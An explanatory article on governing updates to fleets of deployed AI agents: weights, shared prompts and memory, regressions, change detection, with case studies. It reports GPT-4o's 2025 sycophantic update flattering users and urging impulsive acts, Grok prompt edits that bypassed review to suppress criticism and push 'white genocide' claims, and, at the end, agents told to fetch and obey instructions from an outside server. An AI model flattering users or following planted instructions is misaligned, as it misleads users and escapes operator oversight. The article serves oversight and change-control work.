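# Governing model and memory updates across fleets of deployed AI agents

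## What an agent fleet is and what its updates change

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and data that let it carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can look up an order, compare it with a returns policy, issue a payment and write to the customer, using the result of each step in the next, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for another. Companies often run many agents at the same time, and these usually share components such as a model, instructions, a store of notes and a set of reference documents. A fleet is a group of agents in use at the same time that share at least one such component.

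Because the agents in a fleet share components, a single change can alter how all of them behave. Governing updates means deciding who may change a shared component, what they must check beforehand, how many agents receive the change at first, and how to undo it. The right answers depend on the component, because a new model, a reworded instruction and a note that one agent leaves for the others reach the fleet by different routes.

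The example from here on is an invented retailer whose fleet of 10,000 agents handles refund requests. Each agent completes 100 tasks a day, so the fleet completes one million. A mistake in one task out of every thousand therefore affects 1,000 customers a day.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to its input. The model has no memory of its own. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, explains that a model samples a new answer on every call and retains nothing from earlier calls except what the caller puts back into its input.

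That caller is the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, divides it into six components: an interface for observations, a manager for the model's context (the text it receives as input), a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for the state of the work, and a layer that checks and limits what the agent does. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, also counts the fixed instructions as part of the scaffold. For governance, it helps to distinguish the instructions from the scaffold, because the operator (the organisation that runs the fleet) can rewrite instructions without changing any code.

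Suppose a customer of the retailer reports that a blender arrived broken and asks for a refund. The surrounding software opens a session and assembles the model's first input, which contains the customer's message, a description of each tool the agent may use, and the retailer's standing instructions, for instance that agents may refund up to $200 without asking a person. These standing instructions are part of the shared context, the instructions, settings and files that the operator supplies to every agent. The agent then searches the retailer's documents, which are retrieval data, for the warranty terms on blenders. It also checks the shared memory, a store that agents write to during their work and that other agents later read, and finds a note from last week that one courier's parcels often arrive crushed. From all this text, the model proposes a next step, a call to the refund tool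 with an order number and an amount. The surrounding software checks that the agent has permission and runs the tool, which is the only part of the system that moves money. The software then adds the result to the input and calls the model again for the next step.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put much the same division into a formula. The action an agent takes at step *t* is

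*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at that step, *m*ₜ is what it has retrieved from memory, and *Q* is the task specification, including any constraints, which stays fixed while the task runs. The function π, the agent's policy, stands for the model at work inside its software. The memory term has a formula of its own, *m*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *Q*): a retrieval step *R* picks out of the whole store *M*ₜ whatever seems relevant. An update can therefore leave the customer's request exactly as it was and still change the action, by changing π (new weights), *Q* (new instructions) or *M* (new entries in the store).

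The same visible fault can come from different components. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes agents that asked a user a reasonable question, got the answer and asked again, in 45 to 67% of episodes across three models. When the researchers changed the surrounding software so that the input included the agent's own earlier question, the repetition fell to zero on both models they tried. Later, an edit to one model's weights brought the repetition back, even with the repaired software. An operator who sees refund agents asking twice for an order number cannot tell from that behaviour alone which component to change.

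The parts also depend on each other. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports that the company's engineers had added resets to the surrounding software to compensate for one model's tendency. The company's Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had that tendency, so the resets only added overhead.

### Three update channels

An update channel is a route by which a change reaches the fleet. Code in the tools and surrounding software changes through ordinary software releases, which engineers have decades of practice with. Agents add three channels. The first is model weights, which change when a developer trains a new version of the model and the fleet moves to it. The second is shared context, which changes when the operator edits instructions, settings or files, including the list of tools and permissions. The third is shared memory and retrieval data, where agents receive new text when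 they look it up.

The second and third channels work because, as *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) notes, changing a model's input can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Developers increasingly rely on this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes how their effort has shifted since 2022 from the weights to the input and then to the surrounding infrastructure.

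Commercial platforms treat some of these components as one package. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define your agent* defines an agent as a versioned configuration that bundles the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools and the skills (guidance files for particular kinds of work). Any change to the bundle creates a new version, numbered from 1, and the operator can list all versions. Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes a similar package of instructions, tools, skills and data, which the operator can save and reuse by ID.

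In Anthropic's scheme, moving the refund fleet to a new model raises the version number by one, and so does adding one sentence to its instructions, however different their effects. Changes to the contents of shared memory don't raise the number, because the operator attaches memory separately when a session starts. If that memory changes midweek, version 7 of the refund agent can act differently on Friday than on Monday, and the agent's version history won't show why.

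The kinds of shared text can be told apart by who writes them and when agents read them. The operator writes shared context, and every agent receives it regardless of the task. Whoever maintains the documents writes retrieval data, and agents search it only when a task calls for it. Agents themselves write shared memory. Hu and colleagues draw a similar line between retrieval from static outside sources and memory that grows out of an agent's own activity, though they concede that recent systems blur it.

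Anthropic's *Using agent memory* shows how these categories can blur. The product keeps memory as text files, which agents can read and write by default. An operator can also fill a store in advance with, say, formatting standards, and make it read-only. Because the operator writes that store and agents can't, it is retrieval data, even though the product calls it memory. The software also adds a short description of each store to the system prompt, and that description is shared context. Text can also move between categories. If a supervisor at the retailer copies the note about the courier into the standing instructions, all 10,000 agents will receive it on every task, instead of only the agents whose searches retrieve it.

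These boundaries matter most for approval. Someone has to decide to change the instructions, so someone else can review the change first. But agents add to memory during ordinary work. If a fleet handles a million refund tasks a day and one in a thousand leaves a note, the memory store gains 1,000 entries a day without anyone deciding to update it.

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such notes become available in a commercial memory service that some of the team build. Other agents could find an entry by search a median of 0.83 seconds after an agent finished writing it, though the team timed only eight entries. In a separate trial, agents in the same fleet found the entry in 117 of 120 attempts. In the other three, similar entries ranked above it, so an entry available to a whole fleet may not reach every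 agent.

The table compares the channels. Shared memory and retrieval data have separate rows because different parties write them. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, memory store or search index.

| Channel | Who can write the change | How fast it spreads | Can a person read it? | What an earlier version consists of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, or whoever trains it further | Slow to produce; then reaches every session that uses the new model | No | An earlier snapshot of the model |
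| Shared context | The operator | Reaches every session that starts with the new version | Yes | The earlier text and settings |
| Shared memory | Any agent with write access, and the operator | About a second in the service that Margalit and colleagues timed | Yes, entry by entry, though there may be thousands | Saved versions of each entry, or a snapshot of the whole store |
| Retrieval data | Whoever maintains the documents | As soon as the search index includes the new document | The documents, yes; a numerical search index, no | A snapshot of the documents and of the index |

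### Why reading a change seldom shows its effect

A person can read most of what passes through the second and third channels, but its effects are harder to predict from reading than those of a code change. When a programmer shortens a refund window in code from 60 days to 30, a colleague who reads the change can often work out which requests it will affect, because a programming language gives each line a fixed meaning. If the same rule is in an agent's instructions, its effect depends on how the weights respond to it together with everything else in the input, which a reviewer cannot trace by reading.

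*Insights Generator* (2026) describes an automated editor that added one sentence to an agent's prompt, telling it to give its best estimate whenever it was unsure of a value. The agent's test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58. It had been correctly leaving some cells blank, and now it filled them with guesses, which explained 12 of the 13 tasks that went wrong. A similar sentence about missing purchase dates would look helpful in the refund agents' instructions, but it could lead them to invent dates instead of asking for them.

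The size of an edit to an agent's instructions is no guide to how the agent's results will change. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions that divide a task among copies of itself, and had outside models judge each result six times against a fixed reference. The correlation between the share of text rewritten and the change in verdicts lay between −0.12 and +0.03. Edits that touched at most 5% of the text swung the verdicts from nearly all wins to nearly all losses, or the reverse, in 22 to 28% of cases; for edits above 30%, the figure was 25 to 32%. Some of these swings are due to chance, since each version ran only once. In one case, two successive versions were identical to the byte, but the first run won all six verdicts and the second got stuck checking the same log and lost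 all six. An operator may therefore learn little more from trying a new instruction once than from reading it.

Confining an edit to one part of the system doesn't help much. *Inherit-MAS* (2026) tested changes to the workflows of cooperating agents on two benchmarks. Only 24 of 466 changes improved results on the first and 134 of 1,180 on the second, and how local a change was did not indicate its quality.

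The purpose of an edit may be a poor guide to its effect. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents revise agent code after a language model has studied one of their failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, against about 16 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. On 58 tasks, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. These edits changed program code, so even code is hard to judge by reading when it shapes what a model sees and does. However, the logs come from older models, and the paper's own experiments with two small models had more mixed results. Compared with feedback on a similar failure, feedback on a specific failure raised the repair rate for that failure by 20 percentage points in one model and by a statistically insignificant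 7 points in the other.

Agents may also follow an instruction and still not produce the result its author wanted. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested files of standing instructions on four coding agents. The agents generally followed the instructions, ran more tests and explored more widely. Costs rose, but success rates did not change significantly.

Part of the explanation is the length of the tasks. According to *AgentDiff* (2026), a small variation in the input can alter an early thought or tool call and then affect the rest of the task. The paper also reports that rewordings that leave the requested answer unchanged disturb agents more than layout changes do. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early mistake can cascade into actions with serious effects.

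Reading an update works better when the change is to something that the surrounding software or a tool enforces. If the refund tool itself rejects any payment over $200, a reviewer who sees that limit change to $2,000 knows that the agents can now refund up to $2,000 and no more, whatever the model does. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes one such method, AgentRiskBOM, which compares versions of an agent by their permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies. A reviewer can learn from this comparison what an agent may now do, but needs tests to find out how often the refund agents would actually pay out more than $200.

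### Terms for managing an update

Software engineers already have terms and practices for managing changes, and Ge and colleagues apply many of them to agents. *Change control* is the set of rules for proposing, assessing, approving and recording a change. For an agent, the record has to cover prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as code, so that people can trace a result to the configuration that produced it. At the retailer, these rules would set out who may raise the $200 limit and what evidence they need.

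A *regression* is something the system did correctly before an update and does wrongly after it. An average score can hide regressions. The typical edit in He's logs broke about 6 tasks but still produced a net gain of about one task.

*Staged release* means giving an update to a small part of the fleet first, then to more agents only if the results are acceptable. If the retailer starts with 100 of its 10,000 agents, a fault in one task per thousand affects about 10 customers on the first day, compared with 1,000 if every agent changes at once.

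*Rollback* means returning a fleet, or one of its components, to an earlier version. It changes what the agents do next but does not recover refunds they have already paid.

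## Updates to model weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes new versions of the models in ChatGPT. Engineers take a base model and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training software scores each one and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. How much each signal counts affects how the finished model behaves.

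An update usually combines several changes. OpenAI's engineers often test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it for launch. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the company released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o.

The retailer could also train a model further on its own refund cases, though a large enough modification brings legal duties in the European Union. But this option is becoming less available. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model also shuts down when its base model does. An operator that depends on such a provider mostly receives weights that another company has trained and tested for purposes much broader than refunds.

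### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but together they made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One change had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

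The new version had gone through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, which don't include flattery. An A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, suggested that people liked it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

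Those testers had not named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh the testers' vague impression against good numbers, and it launched the update. The A/B test was a poor way to resolve the conflict because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users liked the answers. A model trained too far towards pleasing users can score higher on such a test.

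OpenAI's GPT‑4o update reached all ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. Staff monitored early use and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The system prompt edit had changed shared context as a stopgap for a fault in the weights, but neither it nor the rollback could withdraw advice the model had already given.

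OpenAI then committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be slight.

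OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers records new versions of the model behind ChatGPT on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The three entries, which are worded almost identically, give the date and a link to further information but do not themselves describe any change in behaviour. An operator that reads only the changelog would know when to run its tests but not which changes in behaviour to test for.

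### Snapshots, pinning and retirement

An operator's software requests a model by name, and that name may refer permanently to one snapshot or move to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives examples of both. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 referred to a single snapshot dated 29 September 2025, while claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic has since dropped dates from its names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but refers to one fixed snapshot. Operators therefore have to check the provider's documentation, because the form of a name doesn't reliably show whether the snapshot behind it can change.

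Pinning means choosing a model name that always refers to the same snapshot. If the refund fleet uses chat-latest, a name that OpenAI points to newer models over time, all 10,000 agents get a new model on a day that OpenAI chooses. Pinning lets the retailer test the replacement first and decide when to switch. OpenAI recommends its numbered models over chat-latest for production use.

Pinning fixes the weights but not the software that serves them. Anthropic warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, even when the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding error that had degraded how two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, understood images. It kept the models' names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A refund agent that examines photographs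 of broken blenders could have begun deciding some cases differently that day, even though the retailer had changed nothing.

A pinned snapshot also has an end date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November, fourteen months after the date in the snapshot's name. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for less. It gave six months for GPT-5, whose general name and dated snapshot will both stop working on 11 December 2026, and three months for two GPT-4o snapshots that end on 14 January 2027.

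Providers handle the retirement date differently. Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, and Google typically returns the same error for its retired models. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's and other companies' models through its cloud service, lets customers choose whether each standard deployment stops working at retirement, upgrades automatically at retirement, or upgrades as soon as a new default version appears. If the retailer does nothing before the deadline, the first option would stop all 10,000 agents at once, and the second would move them all at once to a model that the retailer may never have tested. Retirement also removes a version that the retailer might have wanted to return to.

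### Regressions behind a better average

Newer models usually score higher on average, but they can still introduce regressions, which are cases the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the retailer runs both models on 100 past refund cases, and the old model handles 80 correctly. The new model corrects 7 of the old model's 20 errors but introduces 5 regressions. Its score is 80 + 7 − 5 = 82, and the 2-point gain alone doesn't show those regressions.

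Researchers call each of those 5 cases a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. The change in accuracy is the share of cases newly right minus the share newly wrong, so the same 2-point gain could come from 2 improvements and no regressions, or from 22 improvements and 20 regressions. If the 5% rate held across the fleet's one million daily tasks, the new version would fail 50,000 tasks a day that the old one would have got right. However, 100 cases are too few to estimate the rate closely.

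Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in five updates within families of openly available models, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. They report negative flips as a share of the cases that the old model got right, which would turn the retailer's 5% into 5 out of 80, or 6.25%. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, yet every update caused negative flips. Each update broke 10 to 17 problems that the old model had solved in a small programming set, and 17 to 40 in a larger one.

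One example is a school arithmetic problem about a teacher who has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old model correctly answered 7,425, but the new one answered 2,925 because it counted the weekday classes once instead of five times.

Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence on a case predicted that the case would flip. They ranked cases from least to most confident and calculated how often a case that flipped ranked above one that didn't. This measure, known as AUC, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Across the five updates, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.84 for multiple-choice questions from one benchmark. It was only 0.44 to 0.64 for the smaller set of programming problems, so low confidence was little better than chance at predicting which programs would break. Other warning signs, including how far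 the new model's word probabilities had moved from the old one's, worked better on some tasks and updates and worse on others.

The pair also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best case they describe, this caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases it gave no clear net gain, because reverting also loses correct answers from the new model. Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered single questions with no separate reasoning phase. An agent works over many steps, so its flip rate could differ considerably.

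Developers can reduce flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the main methods, including one by Xie and colleagues that seeks the most accurate model with a negative flip rate capped at zero or a small constant. Because a hard cap is difficult to train against, they replace it with distillation, which rewards the new model for imitating the old one's outputs. Other researchers combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new model's case by case. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes work by Schumann and colleagues on weight interpolation, which blends the old and new weights to reduce flips while keeping most of the gains. In image classification, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) traces some flips to added categories, which shrink the margins between existing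 ones, and trains the new model to preserve the old margins.

All of these except choosing between two answers require access to the weights or the training process. The retailer could run the old and new models side by side, at extra cost, but only until the provider retires the old one. The warning signs that Sheng and Lu tested would not help it choose between answers from a closed model, because those signs rely on internal values that providers don't expose.

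### Detecting an unannounced change

An operator that suspects a provider has changed a model can compare the model's outputs over time, since it can't inspect the weights. It records answers to a fixed set of prompts, sends the same prompts again later, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, because answers vary from call to call even when the model stays the same.

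*You've Changed* (2025) converts each generated text into numerical features and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the retailer measured sentence length, for example, the test would find the length at which the share of shorter sentences differed most between the old and new samples. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead compares the provider's output with output from a reference copy of the model, which the tester must have. Its prompts resemble ordinary traffic so that a dishonest provider can't recognise them as a test and send them to the genuine model.

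*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) aims to make continuous monitoring cheap. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the top-scoring token. A small change in the weights usually leaves that token on top. But for some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are nearly tied, and the output varies between them even at zero. Almost any change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts picking the same token every time.

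To find border inputs, the team's software sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. A later check sends five of them three times each. If the model hasn't changed and each prompt is an exact tie between two answers, a prompt's three answers will all match by chance one time in four (2 × ½³). Checking a single prompt would therefore raise many false alarms, but all five prompts would each give three matching answers only about once in a thousand checks.

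In tests on nine open models altered by known amounts, the method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest method that also uses only model output reached 0.88 for $67. Daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints (models as served by particular providers) over 23 days detected lasting changes in 8. A public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred when the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. That name included a version number, so a specific name protects an operator only if the provider promises not to change the model behind it.

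An operator can't tell from such a check whether the weights or the serving software changed, or whether the model got better or worse. The check is also becoming harder to run. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was hidden too. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Operators using these models can still compare ordinary text, but this is less sensitive to small changes and takes more samples.

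### Gates before adoption

When a model change is announced or detected, the operator must decide whether the new model is good enough for its own tasks. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue that the provider can't decide this, because its tests don't cover each customer's requirements. In their framework, the deployer (the operator, in a fleet) writes production contracts, which are measurable rules that a model must satisfy. The deployer sorts its test prompts into categories by risk, runs each prompt several times and scores each category separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contracts and blocks adoption if any category falls short. Staff can then revise the prompt or workflow, or switch to a fallback, and test again.

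One example is a coding assistant that must pass over 95% of its database tests, format all of its structured output correctly and commit no security violations. For the refund fleet, one category might cover requests with no purchase date, and its contract might require agents to ask for the date in at least 98% of runs. A new model that writes better emails but invents more dates would fail, even if its overall score rose.

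The three researchers tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code for logins and databases stayed mostly stable between models, while structured output changed more. One model wrapped its results in an extra layer of data, and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. Differences like these can break the software that receives an agent's output. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but chance could also explain it, since some identical prompts passed on one run and failed on another. The trial was too small to show how often a gate would catch a harmful update or block a good one.

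A gate can block an update only if the operator controls when the update arrives. If a model name moves to a new version or the serving software changes, the agents are already using the new version when the tests run, so the operator needs a signal to start the tests. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that banks face this problem because a provider can change a validated model without triggering the bank's change control. The paper proposes a system that regularly queries the provider's API for the model version in use and can automatically change an agent's approval status when the reported version changes. This would detect a new version that the provider reports, but detecting a change under the same version name would still require comparing outputs.

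Chishti and colleagues leave several problems open. They chose their prompts by anticipating failures and have no measure of how much relevant behaviour a test set covers. They set thresholds by intuition, which risks false alarms if a threshold is too strict and missed regressions if it is too lenient. They don't know how many runs are enough to call a model's behaviour stable, or how to keep the cost of constant testing down. Deployers also can't easily find the cause of a failure. If refund agents stopped asking for purchase dates, the retailer might be unable to tell whether the cause was new weights, a new safety filter or randomness. Moving to another snapshot would be the right remedy only if the cause was new weights.

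## Updates to shared instructions and settings

An operator can change how its whole fleet behaves without changing the weights, by editing the text and settings that the surrounding software supplies to each agent. These include the system prompt, tool descriptions, instruction files for particular kinds of work, rules for trimming long conversations, and default settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. The software reads most of them when a session starts and applies some on every call to the model. If the refund agents work around the clock, each starts a new task about every 14 minutes, so an edit made at noon reaches all 10,000 by about 12:15.

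OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, keeps much of this text in one folder. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AGENTS.md contains the operating rules, SOUL.md sets the agent's tone and behavioural limits, and HEARTBEAT.md contains a checklist for periodic background work. TOOLS.md contains notes about tools but doesn't control which ones the agent can use. Agents can also modify their own configuration, so rules that cover only the operator's edits would miss some changes.

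Edits to these files often help. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), agents with a revised skill file took the required action more often in a sandbox, and judges who didn't know which version an agent had used rated the final results modestly higher. Even moving text around can change what agents do. In *SkillJuror* (2026), spreading a skill's guidance across supporting files raised the share of steps that agents spent on it from 5.4% to 10.8%, and the number of separate skill resources they used per run from 1.18 to 3.85.

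### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly through the API.

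On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in an in-product message and later added notices and a selector for raising the setting, but most users kept the default. On 7 April, the company restored the higher setting and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". It had misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality.

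The second change removed old reasoning from resumed sessions. The software normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also caches recent input to make the next call cheaper, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity, and resuming the session then means processing the whole conversation again. On 26 March, engineers released a rule meant to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

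A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The agent kept working, but it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

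This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic describes these stale sessions as a corner case, but the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2026), commenting on *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

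The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because the new model tended to write at length, engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Older models received the line too. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

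The table shows when each change was active.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Repeated deletion of reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Active | | |
| 26 March to 6 April | Active | Active | |
| 7 to 9 April | | Active | |
| 10 to 15 April | | | |
| 16 to 19 April | | | Active |

Users who manually chose high effort and never left a session idle would have had none of these problems until 16 April, while those who kept the default effort and returned to idle sessions would have had two at once in late March. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems initially.

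An average across all sessions can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose a similar bug affected 5% of refund tasks and raised their failure rate from 2% to 6%. The fleet-wide rate would rise only from 2% to 2.2%, which could look like ordinary variation, although 2,000 more customers a day would get a wrong result. The retailer would see the failure rate triple if it looked only at the affected kind of session.

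Records of what agents do can also reveal a decline in quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that a programmer notices such a decline while working with the agent, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. Refund agents work without a programmer watching, so a decline in their work could go unnoticed in the same way.

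Anthropic has since tightened its change control. It plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit, and added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, an instruction file for coding agents, so that model-specific changes apply only to the model concerned. More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes that could reduce quality will also go through a soak period (limited use before wider release), more evaluations and a gradual release.

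These controls most directly address the length limit. Broader evaluations could still miss the deletion bug if every test session starts fresh. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had wanted every prompt edit announced, but Anthropic did not promise that. InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who reported that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after the announced reversal. Customers cannot easily check such a report without a published history of the prompt.

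### Grok's instructions in 2025

Anthropic's three changes passed the company's checks. At xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, two prompt edits in 2025 bypassed review altogether.

In February, an xAI employee edited Grok's system prompt, instructing the model to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, the company's founder, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could read the prompt, and xAI removed the line after they pointed it out. Babuschkin said this showed the system working as it should. Public access to the prompt did expose the edit, but only after one employee had changed Grok's answers for the public without a second person's approval.

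The next unauthorised edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, but the person circumvented it. The company promised further checks to prevent edits without review, began publishing its prompts on GitHub, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't say who made the change or how they got past the review.

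In its next failure, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Using ablation, engineers identified three harmful lines: a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and instructions to reflect the tone of a user's post and to reply like a human. The company deleted the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

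Publishing prompts, one of the remedies from May, had not exposed these lines. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. Reviewers who approve a prompt file can't see text that other code adds later. To check what a fleet is running, an operator needs a record of the complete input the software assembles.

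The wording may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Willison at first suspected that edit, but he also quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change can't push other models into racism. xAI's ablations are evidence that the three lines mattered for Grok, but they don't rule out a weakness in its weights that made those lines more dangerous.

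### Instructions from an outside server

Anthropic and xAI controlled the servers and code that supplied their agents' instructions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, supplied instructions to other people's agents. An owner sent an agent a link to a skill file with instructions to add a recurring task to the agent's own HEARTBEAT.md. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces that task as it stood on 30 January. The task was to fetch another file from Moltbook's website and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last check.

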